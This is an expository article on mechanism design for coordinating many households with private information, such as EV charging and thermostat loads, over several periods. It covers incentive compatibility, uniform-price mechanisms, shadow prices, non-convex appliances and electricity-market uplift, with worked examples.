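# Mechanism Design for Large Populations of Dynamic Agents with Private Information

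## The coordination problem: many agents, several periods, private information

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of a market, auction or vote so that self-interested people, each of whom knows things nobody else knows, still bring about the result the designer wants. It draws on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) traces the field to a dispute about planned economies. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that economists should compare institutions by how well they communicate knowledge scattered among individuals. Leonid Hurwicz turned that idea into mathematics, and in 1972 he added the question of why anyone would report such knowledge honestly.

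In one version of the problem, a large population shares a limited supply over several periods. For example, a power company may want thousands of households to charge cars and run air conditioners without overloading the network. The company is the coordinator, the party that sets the market rules, collects reports and announces prices or allocations. Each household is an agent that makes its own decisions in its own interest. It is a dynamic agent because a battery's charge or a room's temperature depends on what the household did in earlier hours.

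### The model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Uniform-Price Mechanism Design for a Large Population of Dynamic Agents*, pose the problem in a form that covers batteries, electric cars and thermostats alike. There are N agents and K periods. In period k agent i has a state xᵢ(k), such as the charge in its battery, and takes an action aᵢ(k), the amount of the resource that it uses. The state then moves according to

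xᵢ(k+1) = fᵢ(xᵢ(k), aᵢ(k); θᵢ).

The agent's type θᵢ is its private information: its preferences, how its state responds to its actions, and its current state. Actions must stay within physical limits, such as a charger's maximum output.

In each period the agent gets a value Vᵢ(xᵢ(k), aᵢ(k); θᵢ), expressed in money, and makes a payment. Its utility is total value minus total payment, a form economists call quasilinear. Under this assumption, a dollar counts the same for everybody, and payments between the agents and the coordinator shift money around without changing the total. The assumption is a poor description of people who fear risk or run short of cash, and Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), in their survey *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, note that theorists know much less about the best rules in those cases.

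Since payments cancel out, the coordinator can judge a plan by the agents' total value minus the cost of supply. The efficient plan is the set of actions that solves

maximise Σₖ Σᵢ Vᵢ(xᵢ(k), aᵢ(k); θᵢ) − Σₖ σₖ(Σᵢ aᵢ(k))

subject to the state equation above and to Σᵢ aᵢ(k) ≤ D(k) in every period. Here σₖ is the cost of procuring the total amount for period k, and D(k) is the capacity, the most that all agents together can use in that period.

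Li and colleagues call the valuation strictly convex in the action, but the maximisation requires a concave valuation, under which each further unit adds less value than the one before. With a convex valuation, an agent would tend towards all or nothing, and comparing the value of one more unit with its cost would no longer identify the best plan. Their own worked case is concave, since it puts a negative coefficient on the squared distance from a target.

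A small example makes the symbols concrete. N car owners charge over two periods, and every car starts empty. An owner buys a₁ units in the first period and a₂ in the second, so the charge is y₁ = a₁ and then y₂ = a₁ + a₂. The owner's value is

−½(y₁ − 4)² − ½(y₂ − 6)².

The owner wants 4 units by the end of the first period and 6 by the end of the second, and dislikes large misses far more than small ones. Power costs the coordinator 1 per unit, and capacity is 3N units in each period. The owner's type is the pair of targets, 4 and 6. To keep the arithmetic short, all owners have the same targets, but the coordinator does not know that.

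Li and colleagues write the linear version of their model as x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·a(k) and assume that B is negative. The example fits this form, with A = 1 and B = −1, if the state is the charge still needed, which starts at 6 and falls by one for each unit bought.

If power were free and unlimited, each owner would take 4 units in the first period and 2 in the second. N owners would want 4N units in the first period, but only 3N are available. The second period has spare capacity, but an owner who gets only 3 units in the first will want 3 in the second instead of 2, so the coordinator has to plan both periods together.

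### Why the coordinator cannot just compute the plan

If a planner knew every agent's type, finding the efficient plan would be a routine calculation, even for a large population. *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (2025) makes this point for a charging station, where an operator who faced no uncertainty and knew how much each driver valued each session could assign the sessions optimally. But only the drivers know their valuations, so the operator has to ask, and a driver may overstate a valuation to get a better slot.

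Suppose the coordinator in the charging example asks 100 owners for their first-period targets and hands out the 300 available units free, in proportion to the answers. If everyone reports a true target of 4, everyone gets 3. An owner who instead reports about 5.35 gets the full 4 units, and the other 99 get 2.99 each, a loss they would hardly notice. If all the owners inflate their reports this way, each gets 3 units again and the reports are useless to the coordinator.

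False reports also do harm by distorting the schedule. *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which an algorithm schedules charging for two electric cars to keep total cost low, but only one car reports truthfully. The other car's false data lead the algorithm to move some of the truthful car's charging from after midnight to before it, and the total cost rises. The usual remedy is a payment that makes lying expensive, and most of mechanism design is working out what that payment should be.

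### Mechanisms and the revelation principle

A mechanism specifies the messages each agent may send and a rule that turns every combination of messages into an allocation and payments. An English auction is a mechanism, and so is a power exchange that accepts bids every hour. Once the coordinator has announced the rule, the agents face a game, because each agent's result depends on everyone's messages. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A mechanism implements the efficient plan if it has an equilibrium in which the allocation equals that plan, whatever the agents' types are. In the theory, the coordinator can generally commit to the rule in advance. An agent who expected the company to rewrite the tariff after seeing the reports would have good reason to hide information.

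The revelation principle greatly reduces the range of mechanisms a coordinator must consider. In a direct mechanism, each agent's only message is a report of its type, and the mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is an equilibrium. Under this principle, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the truthful outcome of some incentive-compatible direct mechanism, so a coordinator looking for the best attainable result can search only among direct mechanisms. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, extended it independently over the next few years.

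The proof starts with any market rule and any equilibrium of it, in which an owner with targets (4, 6) sends the bid m(4, 6). The coordinator builds a new rule that collects reported targets, works out the bid that an owner with those targets would have sent, and applies the old rule to the bids. An owner with targets (4, 6) who reports (5, 6) gets the outcome that the bid m(5, 6) would have produced in the old market. The owner could have sent that bid there but preferred m(4, 6), so the false report brings no gain. The same argument works if agents tolerate small losses. If no bid in the old market beats the chosen one by more than some amount ε, no false report under the new rule beats the truth by more than ε.

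The revelation principle helps establish what is possible, but actual markets need not look like direct mechanisms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written to explain that year's economics prize, describes the usual procedure as solving the problem with direct mechanisms and then translating the solution into a more realistic institution. A household, for example, would probably prefer such an institution to a direct mechanism that required it to report the thermal properties of its walls.

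The revelation principle guarantees a truthful equilibrium, but a direct mechanism can have other equilibria too. Suppose two agents earn nothing if both tell the truth or both lie, and lose 1 if only one of them lies. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is both lying. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) uses a similar example and proves that replacing every mechanism with a direct one is harmless in all environments only if the designer assumes that the agents will play the equilibrium the designer likes best. With quasilinear utility, private values and independent types, the designer can make truth the only equilibrium, at an arbitrarily small cost, by adding payments that leave truthful agents' expected payments unchanged. But the added payments make one agent's bill depend on another agent's report, and they may have to be large, so a market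 that charges everyone the same price for a unit cannot use them.

Multiple periods add a further complication if agents keep learning and reporting as they go. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) proves a revelation principle for such settings. It also cites Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), who show that the principle can fail in multistage games under sequential equilibrium, a demanding equilibrium concept for games with several moves, but holds under a more permissive one. The model of Li and colleagues avoids this difficulty because each agent reports once, before the first period.

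### How strong a reason to tell the truth

"Truthful reporting is an equilibrium" can mean several things, depending on what an agent must believe about the others for honesty to be its best choice. Let Uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) be the utility of agent i, whose true type is θᵢ, when it reports rᵢ and the others report r₋ᵢ.

The most demanding standard is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Truth must be best whatever the others report, honestly or not:

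Uᵢ(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) for every rᵢ and every r₋ᵢ.

An owner in such a market needs no opinion about the neighbours. Ex post incentive compatibility requires the same inequality only when the others report truthfully, but for every combination of types they might have. *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* (2012) describes this property as a lack of regret, meaning that no agent wants to change its strategy even after learning everyone's valuations. Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker still. It requires truthful reporting to be best only on average, given the probabilities the agent attaches to the others' types, when the others also report truthfully. A dominant-strategy mechanism therefore meets the ex post standard, and an ex post mechanism meets the Bayesian one.

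An example from Myerson's lecture shows how much the Bayesian standard can differ from the other two. A seller values an object at 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at 20 or 100, each with probability one half, and each knows only their own value. A mediator who always recommends the price halfway between the reported values gives the traders a reason to lie. A seller with value 0 expects a profit of 30 from honesty and 45 from claiming 80. Suppose the mediator instead has them trade at 50 if the values are 0 and 100, at 20 with probability 5/6 if they are 0 and 20, and at 80 with probability 5/6 if they are 80 and 100. Now a seller with value 0 expects 33.33 from either honesty or lying, and honesty is an equilibrium in the Bayesian sense.

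The seller has an incentive to be honest only while the buyer's value is unknown to the seller. A seller who learns that the value is 100 gets 50 by being honest and 5/6 × 80, or about 66.67, by claiming 80. The plan therefore fails the ex post standard, and also the dominant-strategy standard, which is stricter.

In many settings the two stronger standards are equivalent. With private values, meaning that each agent's value depends only on its own type, the others' types affect an agent only through their reports. If there is a single round of reports, any report the others could make is also one they could make truthfully, so if truth is optimal whenever the others are truthful, it is optimal whatever they report. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, state this equivalence for the strict versions of both standards. They also give an example without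 private values, in which each agent's benefit from a public good is its own type plus γ times the sum of everyone else's. For any γ, suitable payments make truth optimal as long as the others are truthful. But if the others understate their types by 1 in total, an agent does best to overstate its own by γ to correct the error. Private values are a fair assumption for household charging, because a car owner's wish for a full battery depends little on the neighbours' batteries.

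Li and colleagues use a relaxed form of the dominant-strategy standard. A report is an ε-dominant strategy if no alternative beats it by more than ε, whatever the others report:

Uᵢ(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) − ε for every rᵢ and every r₋ᵢ.

Li and colleagues justify this standard by arguing that a person hardly distinguishes a utility of $0.99 from one of $1. This is an assumption about behaviour, and it becomes less plausible as ε grows. Myerson's mediation plan satisfies the definition with ε equal to 16.67, a third of the profit at stake when the two values are 0 and 100, which is too large to be negligible. With a small ε, the standard is nearly as strong as exact dominance. It implies approximate versions of the ex post and Bayesian standards, but not the exact versions, because a tiny gain from lying may remain. Li and colleagues accept this because they want a single unit price per period.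 The classic dominant-strategy rule, in which each agent pays for the loss that its presence causes the others, generally leads to a different unit price for each agent.

The Bayesian standard is much easier to meet, but it requires that someone know the probabilities and that the agents agree on them. *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* reports that researchers who want to rely less on such shared knowledge have converged on imposing the stronger standards. How much is lost by doing so depends on how many ways agents can differ. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, asks when a Bayesian mechanism always has a dominant-strategy counterpart that gives every type the same expected utility and generates the same total value. With finitely many types and outcomes and independent types, this holds exactly when type t's utility from outcome x has the form M(t)·f(x) + m(t) + g(x),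 so that a single number, M(t), captures all differences in types' preferences over outcomes.

Whether the charging example passes this test depends on how the owners can differ. With targets d₁ and d₂, the only terms that mix type and outcome after expanding the squares are d₁·y₁ + d₂·y₂. If owners differ only in the first target, one number is enough to describe their differences. If both targets vary independently, which the second period makes possible, two numbers are needed, and a dominant-strategy counterpart is no longer certain to exist.

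### Who pays, and who may stay away

As well as honest reports, a workable mechanism needs enough money to cover its costs and agents who are willing to take part. Budget balance means that the payments collected cover those made, so the coordinator needs no subsidy. In the charging example, the owners together must pay at least 1 for every unit supplied. Some authors use the term only when the payments collected exactly equal those made. The participation constraint requires that no agent does worse by joining than by staying out. An owner who stays out has an empty car in both periods and a value of −8 − 18 = −26, so the owner joins only if value minus payments is at least −26.

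*Scheduling the Charge of Temporally Flexible Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the same condition to a charging station, where each driver must do at least as well as by leaving the car discharged. It also requires truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy. Designers often leave the condition out. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026), which studies games among dynamic agents, says that most incentive mechanisms do not protect all participants from loss.

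These requirements conflict. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found payments in the early 1970s that make telling the truth a dominant strategy and yield the efficient amount of a public good, such as a bridge. The payments generally do not add up to the cost of the bridge. Returning a surplus to the payers would weaken their incentive to be honest, and throwing it away is wasteful. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget by using the weaker Bayesian standard, but some people who know their own type would rather not take part under their rule, so it suits a tax better than a market that people can leave.

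Myerson's buyer and seller face the same obstacle. A buyer with value 20 will not pay more than 20, and this limit keeps the probability of trade at 5/6 in the best plan that treats the two sides alike. In one case out of twelve, a trade that would benefit both does not happen. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when two people bargain over one object and their possible values overlap, no mechanism that both join voluntarily can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens.

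### What large numbers change

Each agent in a population of thousands has very little influence over the price, so there is reason to hope for better results with car owners than with Myerson's two traders, who each have a great deal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that in auctions of private goods, which one person uses up at the expense of others, the incentive problem can vanish as the number of buyers grows, because each does best to treat the price as given. Electricity is a private good in this sense. For public goods, the problem gets worse as the group grows. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that if people may refuse to contribute, the probability of funding a shared project tends to zero.

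*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) describes a new course-assignment system at the Wharton business school. The training slides told students not to bother with strategy, since each was "only one of 1600 students" and could not influence the clearing price. The system was not exactly strategy-proof, but the administrators accepted this. The paper formalizes their reasoning. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, as the market grows without limit, truthful reporting becomes optimal whenever the others' reports are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every report positive probability. This condition is weaker than ε-dominance with a vanishing ε. In an auction where all buyers pay the same price, one can always construct a knife-edge case in which a single buyer moves the price a lot by understating demand, however many buyers there are. A proof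 of ε-dominance for a large population has to rule such cases out.

An agent's influence is harder to analyze when there are several periods. In a one-period market, an agent can try to shift only one price. With two periods, an owner who misreports the first-period target also changes how much charge the coordinator expects to sell in the second, and may gain through either price. The report describes a whole path of needs, so there are also more ways to misreport. A large population helps only if it makes all these effects small at the same time.

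A large population also does not remove the incentive to misreport when the payment rule is badly chosen. In a pay-as-bid auction each winner pays its own bid, so a buyer who cannot affect anyone else's price still gains by bidding below its true value. Azevedo and Budish classify this auction as manipulable however many bidders take part, and the auction in which every winner pays the same price as strategy-proof in the large.

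## How one price per period can bring about the efficient plan

Suppose every agent is a price taker, meaning it treats the announced prices as fixed. This is approximately true in a large population. A price taker buys until one more unit is worth no more to it than the price. If all agents face the same price in a period, they all stop at the same marginal value, so moving a unit from one agent to another cannot raise the total value. The coordinator still has to find prices at which demand fits the capacity.

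Economists call such prices and the purchases that go with them a competitive equilibrium, or Walrasian equilibrium. Every agent gets the plan it likes best at these prices, and supply matches demand. Milgrom and Watt (2025), in *A Walrasian Mechanism with Markups for Nonconvex Markets*, point out that the prices are also the least information agents need to verify that their own allocations are part of an efficient plan.

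### A competitive equilibrium as a direct mechanism

Li and colleagues build a direct mechanism on this idea. It has four steps:

1. Each agent i reports a type rᵢ.
2. For any list of prices p = (p₁, p₂, …), one per period, the coordinator computes the price response μᵢ(p, rᵢ). This is the plan that an agent of the reported type would choose if it took p as fixed.
3. Among the price lists at which the responses fit within capacity, the coordinator picks the one with the highest total reported value minus supply cost.
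4. Each agent receives its response μᵢ(p, rᵢ) and pays pₖ for every unit it gets in period k.

A price taker who reports truthfully gets the plan they would have chosen at the announced prices. A false report can only replace that plan with another at the same prices, so it cannot make them better off.

The coordinator searches over K numbers, one price per period, while the efficient plan consists of N × K numbers, one for each agent and period. The search could therefore miss the efficient plan. Li and colleagues call an allocation a uniform-price implementable if there is a price list p such that

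aᵢ = μᵢ(p, θᵢ) for every agent i.

If the efficient plan has this property and the reports are true, the mechanism finds it, because the plan is then among those the coordinator compares and no other feasible plan has a higher total.

### Marginal cost plus the shadow price of capacity

To see when such prices exist, write Wᵢ(aᵢ) for agent i's total value over all periods as a function of its plan alone. This is always possible, because the starting state and the actions determine every later state. Let Qₖ be the total that all agents use in period k. In these terms, the efficient plan maximises

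Σᵢ Wᵢ(aᵢ) − Σₖ σₖ(Qₖ), subject to Qₖ ≤ D(k) in every period.

Let ξₖ be the shadow price of period k, the gain in total welfare from one more unit of capacity in that period. It is zero if the period has capacity to spare. At the efficient plan, every agent satisfies

∂Wᵢ/∂aᵢ(k) = σₖ′(Qₖ) + ξₖ.

The left side is what agent i gains from a little more of the resource in period k. The right side is the resulting loss to everyone else, which is the marginal cost of supply plus, if the period is full, the net gain another use of the same capacity would have brought. If the two sides differed, the coordinator could raise the total by giving the agent more or less.

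A price taker solves a smaller problem. It maximises Wᵢ(aᵢ) − Σₖ pₖaᵢ(k) and stops where

∂Wᵢ/∂aᵢ(k) = pₖ.

The two conditions coincide if the coordinator sets

pₖ = σₖ′(Qₖ) + ξₖ.

The right price is therefore the marginal supply cost plus the shadow price of capacity. Physical limits on an agent's actions, such as a charger's maximum output, add the same terms to both problems, so they don't change the result.

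Li, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A Mechanism Design Approach for Coordination of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, give an example with 100 users and one period. User i's marginal value for energy starts at i and falls to i − 1 at one unit, the most anyone can use. Supply costs 20 per unit and capacity is 50 units. At a price of 20, users 21 to 100 would buy 80 units in total, so the price has to rise to 50, at which users 51 to 100 buy one unit each. The shadow price of capacity is 30, because user 50, the next in line, values a first bit of energy at 50 per unit and supplying it costs 20.

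The derivation works only if Wᵢ is concave, since otherwise a plan that meets the first-order conditions need not be the agent's best. Li and colleagues prove that the efficient plan is uniform-price implementable when the state equation is linear and the value is a negative multiple of the squared distance from a target. This is a special case of the classical welfare theorems. In Milgrom and Watt's restatement for agents with quasilinear utility, if all values are concave and all costs convex, a plan is efficient if and only if some price list supports it as a competitive equilibrium.

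For dynamic agents, the condition applies to the value of the whole plan. If the state responds nonlinearly to actions, the combined function Wᵢ may not be concave even when the value is concave in each period's action. For general nonlinear dynamics, Li and colleagues assume that the efficient plan is uniform-price implementable.

The duality gap is another way to test whether prices can support the efficient plan. For any price list, the sum of every agent's best utility at those prices and the coordinator's best profit from selling at them is at least the welfare of any feasible plan, because nobody's best choice can be worse for them than their part in that plan. The duality gap is the lowest such sum over all price lists, minus the welfare of the efficient plan. It is zero exactly when some price list supports the efficient plan. *Social Welfare and Equilibrium in Distributed Microgrid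 Prosumer Coordination* (2026) shows that the gap is zero for a local power line with a household at each node, each with solar panels and an electric car that it can charge or discharge.

### Demand in a period depends on three prices

In the linear-quadratic case one can write the price response down. Drop the agent's index, let yₖ be the state at the end of period k, and let y₀ be the starting state. The state follows

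yₖ = A·yₖ₋₁ + Bₖ·aₖ,

and the agent's value is the sum of βₖ(yₖ − dₖ)² over the periods, where dₖ is the target and βₖ is negative.

It is easier to let the agent choose states instead of actions. Any path of states fixes the actions, because aₖ = (yₖ − A·yₖ₋₁)/Bₖ. Raising yₖ by one then changes the bill in two places. The agent buys 1/Bₖ more units in period k, and because it starts the next period further along, it buys A/Bₖ₊₁ fewer units then. The net cost of raising yₖ by one is

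cₖ = pₖ/Bₖ − A·pₖ₊₁/Bₖ₊₁,

without the second term in the last period. The agent sets this equal to the marginal value, 2βₖ(yₖ − dₖ), which gives

yₖ = dₖ + cₖ/(2βₖ).

Since βₖ is negative, the agent stays below its target when raising the state is costly. Substituting the states back into the expression for aₖ gives the demand in every period after the first:

aₖ = (dₖ − A·dₖ₋₁)/Bₖ + [1/(2βₖBₖ²) + A²/(2βₖ₋₁Bₖ²)]·pₖ − [A/(2βₖ₋₁Bₖ₋₁Bₖ)]·pₖ₋₁ − [A/(2βₖBₖBₖ₊₁)]·pₖ₊₁.

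In the last period the final term drops out. In the first period the starting state takes the place of the previous target, and there is no previous price:

a₁ = (d₁ − A·y₀)/B₁ + [1/(2β₁B₁²)]·p₁ − [A/(2β₁B₁B₂)]·p₂.

Demand in each period depends only on the previous, current and next prices. It falls when the current price rises and grows when either neighbouring price rises, because the agent moves purchases to the cheaper period. Li and colleagues' formula omits the constant terms, and in the first period the numerator of the coefficient of p₁ is A instead of 1, which appears to be a misprint. Neither error affects their conclusions, which rely only on demand being linear in prices.

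The three-price pattern holds only while no limit on the actions binds. In the charging example, an owner facing prices of 0 and then 2 would buy 6 units in the first period and sell 2 back in the second. If the car cannot discharge, the owner buys 5 units in the first period and nothing in the second, and a small change in the second price has no effect. With a third period, the first purchase would then depend on the third price, because the charge bought in the first period carries over unchanged to the third.

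### Solving the charging example

For the car owners, A and B are both 1 if the state is the charge in the battery, β is −½, the starting charge is 0 and the targets are 4 and 6. The price response is

a₁ = 4 − p₁ + p₂ and a₂ = 2 + p₁ − 2p₂.

Capacity is 3 units per owner in each period. The obvious first try is to charge the marginal cost of 1 in both periods.

| Prices (p₁, p₂) | Purchases per owner | First period | Value minus supply cost, per owner |
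|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 1) | overloaded | −5.5 |
| (2, 2) | (4, 0) | overloaded | −6 |
| (2, 1) | (3, 2) | exactly full | −6 |
| (3, 1) | (2, 3) | one third idle | −7.5 |

At prices (1, 1), the owners want 4N units in the first period. Raising both prices to 2 does not reduce this demand, because it depends only on the difference between the prices. Each owner still charges 4 units in the first period and gives up the later purchase. The second period has spare capacity in the efficient plan, so its price must equal the marginal cost of 1. Each owner's first-period demand is then 5 − p₁, which equals 3 when p₁ is 2. At prices (2, 1), each owner buys (3, 2), which is the efficient plan.

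The shadow price of the first period is therefore 1, and a direct check confirms it. With a little more first-period capacity, an owner could move a purchase from the second period to the first. This would leave the supply cost unchanged and the charge at the end of the second period at 5. The first-period charge would rise from 3 towards the target of 4, and at a charge of 3, extra charge is worth 1 per unit.

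Since the owners are identical, the coordinator could have got the same result by giving everyone 3 units in the first period. Prices do better than equal shares when owners differ. Suppose half of them have a first-period target of 5 and the other half a target of 3. At the same prices (2, 1), the first group buys (4, 1) and the second buys (2, 3), so the average is still 3 units in the first period. Each owner is then 1 unit short of the target, which costs ½. With equal shares of 3 units, the first group would be 2 units short, at a cost of 2, and the second would lose nothing, so the average cost would be 1, which is ½ more than with prices.

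### What to do with the surplus

Each owner pays 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, while the power costs the coordinator 5. The surplus of 3 per owner is the shadow price of 1 times the 3 units the owner uses in the full period. When supply cost is proportional to quantity, the total surplus is the sum over periods of the shadow price times the capacity. When marginal cost rises with quantity, the surplus is larger, because all units sell at the cost of the most expensive one. In both cases, the payments cover the cost of supply, so the mechanism meets budget balance unless the coordinator has fixed costs, such as cable upkeep, that exceed the surplus.

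The owners are willing to take part even if they get nothing back. An owner's value at (3, 2) is −1, so utility after paying 8 is −9, compared with −26 for staying out.

The coordinator may still want to return the money, but how it does so affects how much owners buy. If it gave back 1 for every unit bought in the first period, the effective price would fall to 1, and owners would want 4 units again. Giving every owner an equal share of the total almost avoids this. An owner who buys one more unit adds 1 to the surplus and gets 1/N of that back, so with N = 1,000 owners the effective price is 1.999 instead of 2.

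The coordinator can return the surplus exactly by paying each owner the shadow price times the average first-period purchase of the other N − 1 owners. No owner's purchase affects that owner's own rebate. The rebates still add up to the surplus, since each purchase enters the averages of N − 1 other owners with a weight of 1/(N − 1). In the example, everyone gets 3 back and pays 5 net. The coordinator could also spend the surplus on the network. An extra unit of first-period capacity is worth building if it costs less than the shadow price, which is 1 in the example.

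### Appliances that are either on or off

Running a dishwasher is worth nothing to its owner until the machine has received all the energy it needs, and then the value jumps. The value function is therefore not concave, so the argument for a single price no longer applies.

Suppose 1,000 identical machines each need 2 units in a single period with a capacity of 1,000 units. A run is worth 10 to each owner, and supply costs 1 per unit. The efficient plan runs 500 machines, which gives a welfare of 500 × (10 − 2) = 4,000. At any price below 5 per unit, all 1,000 owners want to run their machines, so demand is 2,000 units. At any price above 5, none do. If the coordinator can choose only prices and every machine responds the same way, the only feasible outcome is that no machine runs and the 4,000 is lost.

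At a price of exactly 5, every owner is indifferent between running the machine and not running it. If the coordinator may break the ties, it can pick 500 machines, for example by lot, and all 1,000 owners then have a utility of zero. The coordinator must tell each owner what to do, and it must know the value of 10 precisely to set the price, because at 4.99 every owner would want to run.

Li and colleagues' paper on air conditioners gives a similar example with two users. One values energy at 1 per unit and the other at 3, each can use up to 2 units, supply costs 2 per unit and capacity is 1. The efficient plan gives 1 unit to the second user. They conclude that no price achieves this, because at any price each user takes either 0 or 2 units. At a price of 3, however, the second user is indifferent between all amounts from 0 to 2, so a coordinator who can break ties could assign 1 unit.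 The difficulty comes from requiring the price alone to determine the quantity, which Li and colleagues do by assuming that each user's demand changes continuously with the price.

Tie-breaking is not always enough. With a capacity of 1,001 units instead of 1,000, the best plan still runs 500 machines and leaves one unit idle. In a competitive equilibrium with idle capacity, the price must equal the marginal cost of 1, but at that price all the owners would run their machines, so no price supports the efficient plan exactly. The duality gap is 4, because at a price of 5 the coordinator would earn 5 − 1 on the idle unit.

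A device that switches on and off can also behave like a divisible one. The air conditioners that Li and colleagues model draw constant power while they run, but a higher thermostat setting makes them run for less of the market period, so their energy use can take any value from zero to the maximum.

### Why variety and large numbers help

Suppose the 1,000 machines differ, so that a run is worth 0.01 to the first owner, 0.02 to the second and so on up to 10. A price of 2.502 per unit makes a run cost 5.004. Only the 500 owners with values of 5.01 or more run their machines, which fills the period exactly, and the coordinator does not need to break any ties. Each owner's demand still jumps, but at a different price, so total demand falls in small steps as the price rises.

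The Shapley–Folkman lemma, a result in geometry, makes this general without requiring any variety among the agents. Replacing each agent's value function with its concave envelope, the lowest concave function that lies nowhere below it, gives a pretend economy that has a competitive equilibrium. For a dishwasher, the replacement amounts to pretending that it can run at half power for half the value. In the form that Milgrom and Watt use, the lemma implies that the coordinator can choose an equilibrium plan in which all but a few agents get a feasible option that they like best at the prices. The number of exceptions is at most the number of products, which here is the number of periods.

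With hourly prices for one day, then, the plan would assign at most 24 appliances in the city a fraction of a run, which is impossible. The coordinator can switch those off to stay within capacity, losing at most the value of 24 runs. This loss does not grow with the city, so its share of total welfare shrinks towards zero as the city grows. The argument requires that no single agent's jump grow with the population. For example, a factory that used a tenth of the city's power would remain a problem however many dishwashers there were.

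Coordinators usually cannot compute the efficient plan exactly, so they need a way to tell how far their plan falls short of it. Milgrom and Watt prove that, for any prices and any feasible plan, the shortfall in welfare is at most what buyers and sellers lose, at those prices, by not getting the plans they would have chosen, plus the value of production that nobody consumes. In the example with 500 machines running, a capacity of 1,001 and a price of 5, the owners lose nothing and the coordinator, as a seller, misses a profit of 4 on the idle unit. No other plan can therefore beat this one by more than 4, on a total of 4,000.

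Dahlin and Jain (2020), in *Scheduling Flexible Non-Preemptive Loads in Smart-Grid Networks*, work this out for appliances and cars that cannot be interrupted once they have started. They derive prices from an easier problem in which each appliance can start fractionally at a given time. If the fraction is 0.3, they start a randomly chosen 30 per cent of the appliances of that kind at that time. As each kind of appliance becomes more numerous and each single one smaller, this schedule becomes exactly optimal for the on/off problem. Their prices are not fully uniform, because they add charges and payments for flexibility, which depend on the kind of appliance, to a common energy price.

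In such a scheme, the coordinator has to control the proportion directly. If each of the 1,000 identical machines tossed its own coin, expected demand would be 1,000 units, but the standard deviation would be about 32 units and the period would be overloaded nearly half the time. With a million machines, though, the standard deviation would be about 0.1 per cent of capacity.

Singhal and Mitridati (2025), in *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets*, simulated a neighbourhood market with 24 hourly prices, whose participants had batteries, heat pumps, wind turbines and switchable devices. On average over ten random markets, the duality gap, as a share of total welfare, and the mismatch between supply and demand both shrank as they added participants. Their theorem puts the gap below the largest non-concavity of any single agent. That bound is too small for a market with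 several products, because two separate one-product markets, treated as one, can have a gap equal to the sum of their two gaps. A bound that grows with the number of products, as in the Shapley–Folkman lemma, still implies that the gap is a small share of welfare in large markets.

In their market, the operator covers the remaining mismatch by buying or selling outside at less favourable prices, and recovers the loss through a small fee on every unit traded. The fee balances the budget but may leave a household slightly worse off than if it had stayed out.

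### Uplift, convex hull prices and markups

Wholesale electricity markets face the same obstacle on the supply side, where it is much larger. Power plants have start-up costs and minimum outputs, and one plant can be a sizeable part of a local market. Stevens, Cramton and Toniotti (2026), in *Does Financial Trading Smooth Non-Convex Markets?*, give a small example. One buyer wants 90 megawatt-hours (MWh), and another is willing to pay $20 per MWh. The cheapest plant offers 100 MWh at $30 per MWh, all or nothing. The best plan is to run the plant, serve the first buyer in full and give the remaining 10 MWh to the second. At any price below $30 the plant loses money, and at any price above $20 the second buyer does, so no single price supports the plan.

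US market operators handle this with uplift, a side payment to producers whose market revenue does not cover their costs. In the example, the operator could set the price at $20 and pay the plant an uplift of $10 × 100 = $1,000. PJM, the largest electricity market in the United States, pays about $7.9 million a month in such side payments, according to Stevens and colleagues. At its average load of 88 gigawatts, this is roughly 12 cents per MWh.

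Uplift payments are small, but they weaken the case for a single price because producers receive different amounts for the same product and the published price leaves out part of the cost. *Pricing Short-Circuit Current via a Primal-Dual Formulation for Preserving Integrality Constraints* (2025) adds that uplift makes it hard for a firm to judge whether a new plant would be profitable. Milgrom and Watt object that a producer who expects to have its fixed costs covered has a reason to exaggerate them.

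Convex hull pricing keeps uplift but chooses the uniform price that minimises total uplift. This total includes every participant's lost opportunity cost, which is the difference between what the participant could earn at the price and what it earns by following the plan. According to *Copositive Characterizations of Convex Hull Pricing* (2026), Hogan and Ring introduced the method, and Gribik, Hogan and Pope formalised it.

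In the example of Stevens and colleagues, a price p between $20 and $30 costs the plant (30 − p) × 100 and the second buyer (p − 20) × 10. Their sum falls from $1,000 at a price of $20 to $100 at a price of $30, so the convex hull price is $30. The remaining $100 is the duality gap, which is the loss on the 10 MWh that the plant produces at $30 and the second buyer values at $20, and no uniform price can remove it.

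Convex hull prices use the same construction as the Shapley–Folkman argument. The operator replaces each plant's cost function with the highest convex function that lies nowhere above it and takes the prices from the resulting convex problem. *Dual first-order methods for efficient computation of convex hull prices* (2025) lists the ability to compute the plan and the prices separately as an advantage, but *A Framework for Eliminating Paradoxical Orders in European Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that exact methods are very demanding for large markets with many periods. Operators therefore often use an approximation that lets the on/off variables take fractional values, which gives the exact prices only if every plant's constraints have a suitable form. Somebody still has to pay for the uplift that remains.

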